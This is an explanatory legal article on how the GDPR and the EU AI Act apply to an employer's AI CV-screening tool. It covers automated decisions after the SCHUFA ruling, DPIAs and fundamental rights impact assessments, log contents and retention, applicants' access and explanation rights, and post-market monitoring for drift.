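Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the Court of Justice's judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21) made it riskier for companies to try to avoid this restriction by having a human take the final step, or by selling scores and leaving the decisions to their customers.

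A lender refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender making the formal decision cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

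The ruling concerns credit scores, but its reasoning applies equally to hiring scores. Suppose the employer's recruiters read only the 100 highest-ranked of each month's 2,000 applications. The tool has in effect rejected the other 1,900 applicants, because no human has considered them. Article 22 would probably cover this even without the SCHUFA ruling, since recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

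The ruling matters more if recruiters open all 2,000 files but nearly always follow the ranking. The Court did not specify how often decisions must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. Recruiters who depart from the ranking in 30 of 100 cases are probably making their own decisions, but the employer would struggle to argue this if they departed from it in only one. Recruiters may also depart from the ranking less often after release, as they get busy and come to trust the tool. Article 22 could therefore begin to apply to a system months after release, even if the software has not changed.

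A ranking can be a decision even if it contains no explicit yes or no. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that an online platform's choice to show a user particular content may count as a decision under Article 22, notably when the consequences are serious. Losing a chance at a job is surely more serious than most changes to a news feed.

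The employer is responsible for the decision as long as the vendor is only a processor. A vendor that keeps its own database of candidates and sells the same score to many employers is a controller, in much the same position as SCHUFA.

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a controller can break it even if no applicant complains. The decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. They also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The employer's DPIA should therefore record which of these grounds applies, who can overrule the tool, how often they do so and how a rejected applicant can reach them.

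Necessity for a contract is the most plausible ground for automated decisions in hiring. The authorities' guidelines on automated decisions accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated first sift. That need is harder to argue with 2,000 applications a month. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR, the Digital Omnibus, would make this ground easier to use. According to conference slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a controller could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, last updated on 28 October, describes the proposal as still going through the legislative process, so the stricter rule applies for now.

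### What if someone trained the model unlawfully?

Many deployed tools rely on a model that another company trained, perhaps on personal data it had no right to use. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The answer depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it:

- **The same company trains and uses the model, which still contains personal data.** Authorities have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.
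- **Another company uses a model that still contains personal data.** Authorities should consider whether that company made an appropriate assessment of how the developer trained the model.
- **The model is truly anonymous.** The unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that people put into the model, such as CVs.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. A vendor's assurance that the model "only stores numbers" is not enough to show this.

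The second case is the most relevant to the employer in the example. The Opinion treats the check as part of accountability and mentions looking at where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough where the risks are greater. The declaration of conformity that a provider signs under the AI Act includes a statement on data protection, which authorities may take into account but need not accept as conclusive.

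The law firm Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* warns that deployers can face enforcement action if they skip this assessment. This is demanding for a small employer, which cannot inspect a model's training data. It can realistically ask the vendor for written answers, read what the model company has published and search for rulings. The Opinion does not seem to require an investigation that only an authority could carry out.

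The check continues after the purchase. If an authority rules in 2028 that a model company broke the law, the employer can no longer rely on its 2026 assessment and should review the DPIA. The employer may also need a replacement model, because authorities can order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained one.

### Who must assess fundamental rights?

Fewer organisations must carry out a FRIA than a DPIA, but the FRIA covers a wider range of rights. The law firm Freshfields gives freedom of expression, access to justice and the right to good administration as examples. The GDPR also refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, so this difference is easy to overstate. But a DPIA always starts from the processing of personal data, while a FRIA starts from the use of the AI system.

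Article 27 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for high-risk systems under Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The duty applies to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

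An ordinary private employer is in none of these groups. A clothing retailer that uses the CV-screening tool must carry out a DPIA, because the tool evaluates people automatically as a basis for hiring, but the retailer does not need a FRIA. A city council using the same tool must carry out both. A private bank must carry out a FRIA for its credit-scoring system, but normally not for the tool it uses to hire cashiers.

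The difficult cases are private organisations with public tasks. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, a page in its online edition of the Act, mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private hospital that uses AI to prioritise patients is therefore probably covered. It is less clear whether the hospital must also carry out a FRIA for a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Read literally, Article 27 requires one, because it refers to the type of organisation and not to the service for which it uses the system. This reading seems stronger, since public bodies must also carry out the assessment for their internal hiring, although one could object that recruitment is not itself a public service and that a hotel can use the same tool without a FRIA.

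In April 2025 the network of European human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had already recommended guidance on which private entities owe the assessment.

### What must a FRIA contain, and when must the deployer update it?

Article 27(1) requires six elements. For a council that uses the CV-screening tool, they might look like this:

1. **The process.** The tool ranks applications for office jobs before two recruiters choose whom to interview.
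2. **The period and frequency of use.** The council will use it every month for three years.
3. **The people affected.** These are the applicants, including older people and people with disabilities.
4. **The specific risks of harm to them.** The tool may rank applicants with long periods of illness too low. The council has to take the provider's instructions into account here.
5. **Human oversight.** A trained recruiter checks a sample of low-ranked applications and can overrule the tool.
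6. **Measures if the harm occurs.** The council names a person who can suspend the tool, and sets up a complaints procedure.

Unlike a DPIA, the assessment under Article 27 does not require the deployer to show that the system is necessary. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which the deployer must stop. A council could therefore complete the form by accurately describing a serious risk and listing a weak response, though other laws might prevent it from using the system.

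The deployer must carry out the FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider, so a council does not have to start again for each department. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results by submitting a completed official template. The deployer may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed the system onto the market without the normal conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

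During use, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. This wording gives the deployer some discretion, but claiming that it never considered the matter would be a weak excuse for missing a plain change of fact. If the council planned to use the tool for office jobs and now uses it for social workers, the first and third elements are out of date regardless of its managers' views. The discretion matters more for the fourth element, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a risk has grown.

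It is also unclear whether the deployer has to notify the authority again. The duty to notify applies after the deployer has performed the assessment, and the sentence on updates mentions only updating, so a deployer could argue that one notification is enough. But the authority would then hold an outdated description of the system, which defeats much of the purpose of notification, so sending it important updates is safer.

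### How do the three assessments fit together?

| Assessment | Author | Object | Trigger for review | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA (GDPR, 35) | Controller | Risks to people's rights and freedoms from processing their personal data | At least when the risk changes | None by default; the data protection authority if a high risk remains or if it asks |
| FRIA (AI Act, 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | Harm to fundamental rights from one deployer's use of a high-risk system | When the deployer considers an element changed or out of date | Market surveillance authority |
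| Provider's risk assessment (AI Act, 9) | Provider of a high-risk system | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Regular review throughout the system's life, including new monitoring data | Kept in the technical documentation; authorities on request |

If the vendor finds that its tool ranks foreign degrees too low, it must revise its assessment and may have to correct the instructions. The council then has to review its DPIA and update its FRIA. The retailer only has to review its DPIA, although its applicants face the same problem.

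The original Article 27(4) required the FRIA to "complement" an existing DPIA but did not explain how. Since the 2026 amendment, where the DPIA already meets a requirement, a deployer can cross-reference the relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA. The council could reuse its list of affected applicants this way, but it still has to add whatever the DPIA lacks, perhaps the period of use or the response to a harm. A cross-reference should name a dated version of the DPIA, because a later revision could otherwise change the FRIA without anyone noticing.

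The official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems. An accompanying draft notice gives guidance on who must carry out the assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final template, which the Commission plans to turn into an online tool.

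Some organisations have already built their own FRIA tools and templates. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released free software that guides users through a FRIA. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users give four risk ratings for each affected right, add measures and receive a recalculated risk. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, also from Catalonia, combines both assessments in a 64-page form and tests separately whether each one is necessary. These tools can help deployers prepare, but deployers will still have to transfer the results to the official template.

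### Have the joint guidelines appeared?

The European Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. There was no sign of a published draft by early December 2026, and the expected date has moved several times. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, expected the guidelines early in 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). By March 2026 an official was promising a draft for consultation "in the coming months" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*).

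Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, gave the best indication of the guidelines' content at a conference in Dublin in 2026. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reports that the guidelines will cover the differences between the DPIA and the FRIA, and could allow organisations to combine both in one document. Pažereckaitė expects that anyone who needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA, but not necessarily the reverse, which matches the case of the private employer. Her remarks are not binding, and the final text could differ.

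## What must be logged, and how long may the logs be kept?

To tell whether its impact assessment is out of date, an employer needs to know what its CV-screening tool has been doing. Logs, the records of events that a system generates automatically while it runs, provide most of that information. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require Annex III systems to produce logs, and will require providers and deployers to keep them for at least six months. But a hiring tool's logs hold personal data about thousands of job applicants, so the GDPR limits what the logs may contain and how long anyone may keep them.

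### What does Article 12 require?

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The CV-screening tool must therefore still be able to write logs in its tenth year, but nobody has to keep the first year's logs until then, because the requirement covers recording and not storage.

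The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- **Identifying risks and substantial modifications.** The tool might record a new model version, a changed shortlist cut-off or a sudden drop in scores.
- **Post-market monitoring by the provider.** The vendor needs errors and results from its customers to see whether it must correct the tool.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** The employer needs to see, for example, how often recruiters overrule the ranking.

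For most systems, Article 12 does not list the events to be logged. The provider has to choose them so that the system is traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, has to log ordinary results as well as crashes and error messages, because an unfairly low score looks like normal operation. This costs more and raises more privacy problems than logging only crashes and errors.

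Article 12 also requires only that the system be able to keep logs, and does not expressly require anyone to leave logging switched on. According to *Article 26* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, deployers must use a high-risk system in line with its instructions, which partly fills this gap. A careful vendor will therefore turn logging on by default and tell customers in the instructions not to disable it.

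The AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data produced a match and who verified the result. If a system scans 50,000 faces and reports three matches, its logs must include the input data for those three. They may omit the data for a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise, so a provider needs other evidence to study missed matches.

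### Who has to keep the logs?

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law requires.

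The Act does not define control. If the employer installs the tool on its own servers and the vendor has no access, only the employer controls the logs. If the vendor hosts the tool, the vendor controls them, even when it rents the servers from a cloud company, because it still decides what to store and delete. The employer may also have control if it can download the logs or set the deletion date. An employer that can only view the past 30 days on a dashboard has very little control.

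Read literally, this would let an employer avoid the duty by buying a tool without an export function. Article 13(3)(f) makes that reading harder to defend, because it requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The employer also has to monitor the tool, which it can hardly do without the logs. The sensible solution is a contract that specifies who stores which logs, for how long, and how quickly the other party can obtain them.

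If the tool sends each CV to another company's language model, that company may keep a record of the request, but the vendor can retrieve it only if the contract allows this. The vendor should therefore keep its own log of each request and answer, or at least enough of them to reconstruct what happened.

Under Article 21(2), an authority can demand access to logs under the provider's control with a reasoned request. It must treat what it obtains as confidential. Article 21 does not mention deployers, but they have a general duty to cooperate with authorities under Article 26(12). An employer that deploys a system and has the only copy of its logs would probably still have to hand them over, but the Act should be more explicit about this.

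Article 18 separately requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, the declaration of conformity and any documents from outside assessors until ten years after the system went on the market. Logs from ordinary use are not included. But Annex IV includes test logs in the technical documentation, so if the vendor tests a new version on real CVs, applicants' data could be kept for ten years. The vendor can avoid this by using invented CVs or by keeping only the totals in the test report.

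### What do the draft standards require?

Two standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, which the European standards organisations plan to adopt as a European standard. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written for Article 12. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis, while prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act and can give a presumption of conformity.

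Neither standard was finished in late 2026. The international text had reached the final-draft stage by June, and DIN's entry for the German version, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists a final draft. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after its original due date. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

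A published standard gives companies the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For the quality management standard, this took three months from its adoption on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the same speed, the logging standard would take effect around the start of September 2027, three months before vendors need it.

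To meet the European draft's definition of traceability, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system in use was the version placed on the market and was running within its intended purpose. For the CV-screening tool, that means recording the version, the settings and the type of vacancy with every ranking. Otherwise, nobody could show later that an employer had ranked managers with a tool intended for ranking shop assistants. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, for example when a nightly bias check does not run.

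The draft also requires providers to keep logs until "the harm can be identified and attributed" if a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, which could extend storage well beyond six months. It is debatable whether a lost job opportunity is irreversible, since the applicant can find other work but the employer has filled that vacancy. Discrimination may also become visible only after someone compares many decisions. A vendor that takes the rule seriously could conclude that two years of storage is justified, which a data protection authority might consider excessive.

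CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, describes a log entry as containing a time, the source, the type of event, the data and a severity level. Events that trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, signs of bias or drift, and human intervention. The provider has to choose events according to risk and justify the choice in the technical documentation. It also has to document its retention policy, privacy constraints and what happens when the log storage is full.

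The draft requires error logs to include details such as the failed operation, repeated attempts and recovery steps, according to *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. The draft includes user identities only "where privacy permits", and allows long-term storage only for logs required for a legal or regulatory purpose.

According to the introduction to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. For example, the first customers may discover that the tool fails on two-column CVs, when the vendor never thought to record the layout. The European draft therefore has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. If the vendor adds a field with personal data as a result, the employer has to check its DPIA again.

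### What more does an AI agent's log need?

If the CV-screening tool is a classifier, which takes an input and returns a result, an investigator can learn a lot from the input, the version and the score. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of steps, so an investigator may learn little from the final result about where something went wrong.

The vendor might turn its tool into an agent that reads a nurse's CV, looks up the nurse's licence in a public register, uses a second model to summarise the references and drafts a rejection email. Suppose the register contains two people with the same name, and the agent picks the wrong one, whose licence has expired. If the log contained only the CV and the low score, a reviewer would probably conclude that the model undervalued the nurse's experience, when the mistake was actually in the register search.

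To find it, an investigator needs at least the following:

- **The instructions and permissions.** The log identifies the version of the agent's instructions and the systems it could access.
- **Every tool call.** It records which outside function the agent used, what it sent, what came back and whether the call succeeded.
- **The model version at each step.** The main agent and the summarising model may come from different companies that update them on different days.
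- **Delegated steps.** When one agent gives a task to another, both records need a shared identifier, so that the investigator can follow the chain.
- **Human approvals.** The log shows what the recruiter saw before approving the email, as well as the click itself.
- **Effects outside the system.** A sent email or a changed personnel file remains even after someone restarts the agent.

The international draft covers part of this. It mentions handoffs of decisions between AI systems as a source of log data, and it requires related entries to be linked where the risk makes this necessary, as far as is technically feasible. Its list of logging triggers has no separate heading for tool calls, although it treats the use of external data as something to log. A vendor of AI agents that follows the draft closely could therefore still have to design much of its log without guidance from it.

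Some agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Those notes can help an investigator, but they are not a reliable account of what caused the result, and they may contain guesses about an applicant's health or family. The tool calls and their results are safer to rely on because they show what the agent did.

Detailed logs grow quickly. If the agent logs 15 steps per application, 2,000 applications a month produce 30,000 entries, and a six-month log holds 180,000. Many entries will be about people who never applied, such as referees or the nurse's namesake, so the Irish regulator's concern about people who write to an agent's user also applies to the agent's logs.

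### How does the GDPR limit what a log contains?

Article 5 of the GDPR lets organisations process only the personal data they need for their purpose (data minimisation) and keep them only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of relevant events, not a copy of everything the system processed, so it does not override these limits. To show that the tool ranked an application 412th, the vendor needs a code for the application, the result and the tool's version, but not a second copy of the applicant's photograph and home address.

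An investigator may need the exact input to reproduce a result, which is a good reason to keep the CV but not to copy it into the log. The log can instead refer to the CV in the employer's recruitment system, where fewer people have access and the employer can delete it separately. A language model may give different answers for the same CV, so the log should also contain the original result.

CVs can also reveal illness, trade union membership or religion. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless a specific exception applies. Logging "two-year gap because of cancer treatment" would therefore require an exception, whereas logging "employment gap: 24 months" would mostly avoid the problem.

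Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. For logs, this normally includes encryption, restricted access and a record of who has viewed them. Agent logs need extra care because tool calls can contain passwords or access keys, which the logging software should remove before it writes the entry.

The logs must also be hard to falsify. A common technique is to store in each entry a hash, a short value calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. Deleting an entry also causes a mismatch, so the vendor can instead encrypt the personal fields of each record with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. The hashes still match, but nobody can read the fields. Whether this counts as erasure depends on the strength of the encryption and on whether every copy of the key has been destroyed.

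### Does the six-month minimum override a deletion request?

The exceptions in the two laws are circular. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but not where the controller needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, such as the AI Act's duty to keep logs.

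The six-month minimum is better read as the normal rule, and data protection law "provides otherwise" when one of its more specific rules requires deletion. If storage limitation prevailed whenever the controller no longer needed the data, an employer could delete its logs after a week by arguing that it had finished with them, and the minimum would mean very little. The general GDPR principles still limit what the logs may contain during those six months.

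Four cases show how this might work:

1. **An applicant withdraws after two months and asks for erasure.** The employer deletes the CV, unless it has another reason to keep it. It keeps the coded log record for the remaining four months.
2. **The tool has logged photographs from social media by mistake.** The employer never needed them, so it must delete them at once. The rest of the record can stay.
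3. **National law requires employers to delete applicants' data after four months.** The AI Act gives way and the personal data go after four months. Totals without personal data can remain.
4. **A data protection authority orders the employer to erase unlawfully processed data.** The employer follows the order, even if the log is only two weeks old.

In the first two cases, the employer can comply with both laws because it keeps the record of the event separate from the applicant's documents. If the log contains the entire CV, the employer will break one of the two laws however it responds to the same request.

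The AI Act sets no maximum retention period for logs. Anyone who keeps them for longer than six months must explain why the intended purpose requires it, and the explanation must also satisfy the GDPR. The possibility that logs might be needed one day is not a sufficient reason to keep them. A pending discrimination claim justifies keeping only the records that concern it.

### Can "legal obligation" justify logging before December 2027?

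Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. One such basis is that the processing is necessary to comply with a legal obligation "to which the controller is subject". From 2 December 2027, this basis will cover the logs that the AI Act requires for hiring tools. It does not cover them before then, because no employer or vendor is yet subject to Articles 12, 19 or 26(6) for such a tool.

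A company could point to existing GDPR duties, such as security and the duty to demonstrate compliance, which support keeping some records. But these duties do not specify event logs for AI systems or a six-month retention period, so they are a weak basis for a complete log of every ranking.

A private employer can usually rely on legitimate interests instead. It has to name the interest (such as detecting hiring errors), show that the log is necessary for it, and weigh it against the applicants' interests. A short, coded log should pass this test more easily than a permanent archive of CVs. A city council cannot use this basis for its public tasks and will generally need a basis in the law that governs them. Consent is a poor choice in either case, since applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

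Applicants can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims. They cannot object to processing that a legal obligation requires. When the legal obligation takes effect, the employer should update its privacy notice and DPIA.

The duty will never apply to a tool that stays under the exemption for older systems, so its logs need another legal basis. For a new tool, the duty covers only what Article 12 requires, which does not include reusing logged CVs as test material.

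The vendor's role as a processor also becomes less clear, because Article 19 of the AI Act will require it to keep logs even if the employer wants them deleted. It could be seen as remaining a processor, since Article 28 of the GDPR expressly allows processors to retain data when EU law requires it. It could also be seen as a controller for this storage, because it keeps the logs to meet its own legal duty. The second view seems stronger once the vendor also analyses the logs for post-market monitoring. The contract and the privacy notice should then name both companies.

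### Can applicants see the logs and get an explanation?

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their personal data and to information about its use. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), decided in June 2023, the Court of Justice applied this right to a log of who had viewed a bank's customer data. An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that colleagues had viewed the employee's customer data and asked who had done so, when and why. The Court ruled that people can learn when and why their data was consulted, but normally not the names of staff who acted on the controller's instructions. An exception applies if they need the names to exercise their rights effectively, but the staff's own rights must also be taken into account.

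An applicant can therefore ask when recruiters opened the application and for what purpose. The employer can store a recruiter's code in the log and leave it out of the applicant's copy. The ruling gives no reason to hide that an AI agent opened the file, since software has no privacy to protect. If the agent sent the data to another company, the applicant can normally ask which one, because the Court held in *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21) that people may learn the actual recipients of their data. The employer could not answer if its log left out the agent's tool calls.

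Access to a record is of limited use if nobody can understand it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not.

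For the CV-screening tool, a useful explanation might be: "Your score was 61. With two years of retail experience instead of six months, it would have been 74." The employer can give this explanation in July for a decision made in March only if it knows which version of the tool it used and what data went in. It should either log the main factors when it scores the CV or keep the old version and the CV long enough to run the comparison.

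The vendor may object that this reveals trade secrets. Under the ruling, the controller then has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The employer should make sure that its contract lets it obtain this information from the vendor.

This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also lets people ask the deployer of most Annex III systems to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, even if a human made the decision. The Article 86 right formally applies already, but it has the same timing problem as the monitoring duties. People can use it only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

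### Are logs still personal data without names?

Replacing names with codes, called pseudonymisation, makes a leaked log less harmful but usually does not take the log outside the GDPR. The leading ruling is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) of September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Deloitte did not have the list linking the codes to people.

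The Court decided that the same coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The data remained personal for the Board, which had the list, but would be personal for Deloitte only if it had means of identification that it was reasonably likely to use. The Board still had to tell people beforehand that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty depends on the position of the organisation collecting the data.

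The employer can match every code in its log to an applicant, so the log is personal data for the employer. It is also personal data for a vendor that hosts the CVs. If the vendor sends coded scores to an outside testing firm that cannot identify anyone, the scores may not be personal data for that firm. The employer must still mention this type of recipient in its privacy notice.

The logged content can also identify a person without naming them. In a small town, "Former mayor, now applying for a shop job" may be enough. Hashing an email address adds little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A random code avoids this weakness as long as the employer protects the list that links codes to people.

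### What would the log of the CV-screening tool look like?

The table shows one possible record for a tool that the vendor launches in January 2028. The last column describes each field from the employer's position. Even a field that is harmless on its own becomes part of the applicant's personal data once the employer links it to the application.

| Field | Example | Why the log needs it | Personal data? |
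|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:41 | Puts events in order | Yes, when linked to an application |
| Application code | A-7F3C91 | Connects the entry to a case | Yes |
| Vacancy and employer | Shop assistant, branch 17 | Shows whether the use fits the intended purpose | Not alone |
| Tool, model and settings | Tool 4.2, model 9, top 100 | Shows which version ran | Not alone |
| Reference to the CV | Document 88210 | Allows a later check without copying the CV | Yes |
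| Result | Score 61, rank 412 | Records what the tool did | Yes |
| Main factors | Retail experience: 6 months | Supports an explanation | Yes |
| Warnings | Hidden text found | Reveals errors and manipulation | Yes |
| Recruiter and action | R-08, opened and overruled | Shows human oversight | Yes, about the recruiter and the applicant |

The log leaves out the name, photograph, date of birth and full CV. It also leaves out sex and ethnic origin, although the vendor may need such information in a separate, protected data set to detect bias.

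A retention schedule could look like this, assuming that national law sets no shorter limit:

| Material | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual log records | Six months after the last event in the record | AI Act minimum |
| Records linked to a complaint, lawsuit or incident | Until the case is closed | Legal claims or investigation |
| CVs of rejected applicants | Until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed | Employer's defence; separate from the log |
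| List that links codes to names | As long as the records it unlocks | Access requests and explanations |
| Monthly totals that identify nobody | While the tool is in use | Comparison over time |
| Vendor's technical documentation | Ten years after the tool went on the market | AI Act, Article 18 |

Counting from the last event matters because new events can be added to a record. If the tool ranks an application on 14 March and a recruiter overrules it on 2 April, the six months for the recruiter's action end on 2 October. Deleting the whole record in September would remove that action too early.

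At 2,000 applications a month, the employer will hold about 12,000 records at any time after the first six months. Keeping records for two years would raise this to 48,000, so a single security breach could expose four times as many people. A vendor that hosts the tool for 50 employers of this size holds 600,000 records even under the six-month rule. It should automatically delete records older than six months each day and have its backups expire soon afterwards, because backups can still contain the deleted records.

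## How must a system be monitored while it is in use?

Logs are useful only if somebody analyses them. Article 72 of the AI Act gives this task mainly to the provider of a high-risk system, which must collect data on how the system performs and check that it still complies with the Act. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor its own use of the system and tell the provider about relevant findings. For the CV-screening tool, both duties will probably take practical effect on 2 December 2027.

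### What does Article 72 require?

The Act defines post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use, so that it can see whether it must act immediately to correct or prevent a problem (Osborne Clarke). Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse the data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime (European Commission, *Article 72*). A vendor that only answers complaints does not meet this standard. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks 1,400th usually doesn't know that anything went wrong and so does not complain.

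The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. These cover more than performance, which the Act defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. For example, the tool might rank applicants as accurately as before even though recruiters have stopped reading the files. A vendor that measured only accuracy would not notice that humans were no longer overseeing the tool in practice.

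| Requirement | What the vendor might check during use |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Whether harms appear that the risk assessment missed |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Whether today's applicants still resemble the people in the test data |
| Logging (Article 12) | Whether each customer's installation produces complete logs |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Whether the accuracy figure in the instructions is still right |
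| Human oversight (Article 14) | How often recruiters overrule the ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Error rates, and attempts to manipulate scores with hidden text |

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, if most applicants write their CVs with the same chatbot, the screening tool may start to score CVs in that chatbot's style more highly. The Act does not limit this analysis to systems that the provider or the employer controls, so it probably covers the applicants' chatbots.

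Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Makers of products under Annex I, Section A, can build it into plans they already have under product law, if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have the same option for systems such as credit scoring. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers.

### How can a provider detect drift?

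Drift is a change over time that makes a system less suited to its task. The inputs can change, for example when job applicants start using chatbots. The relationship between the inputs and the right answer can also change, for instance if a certificate that used to indicate a good employee becomes easy to buy.

The first kind is easier to find. Suppose 20% of CVs scored above 70 in the tool's first three months and 35% do so a year later. The vendor can see the change but cannot tell from the scores whether the applicants are better qualified or just have better-written CVs. To find out, the vendor needs to know who did well in the job. That information arrives months later, and only for the applicants the employer hired.

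This problem is common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists missing reference data and the difficulty of detecting drift among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works. A partial solution for the hiring tool is to have experienced recruiters assess a random sample of applications, including low-ranked ones, without seeing the scores. The recruiters can also be wrong, but growing disagreement between them and the tool is a good reason to investigate.

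### Why did lawmakers drop the binding template?

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Article 72 does not specify what the plan must contain. A useful plan for the hiring tool would at least set out what the vendor measures and how often, where the data come from, which results trigger an investigation, and who may switch the tool off.

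The original Act would have settled more of this centrally by requiring the Commission to adopt a binding act on the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026 (*Chapter IX*, the old text as copied online by the law firm Hannes Snellman). That date passed while the amendments were still under negotiation, and the Council adopted its negotiating position only on 13 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Omnibus then replaced the binding act with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027.

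Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons: the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and providers should be able to adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The NIST report offers some support for the second reason, as practitioners described monitoring as highly specific to each use. A template that suits a hiring tool may be of little help to the maker of a surgical robot.

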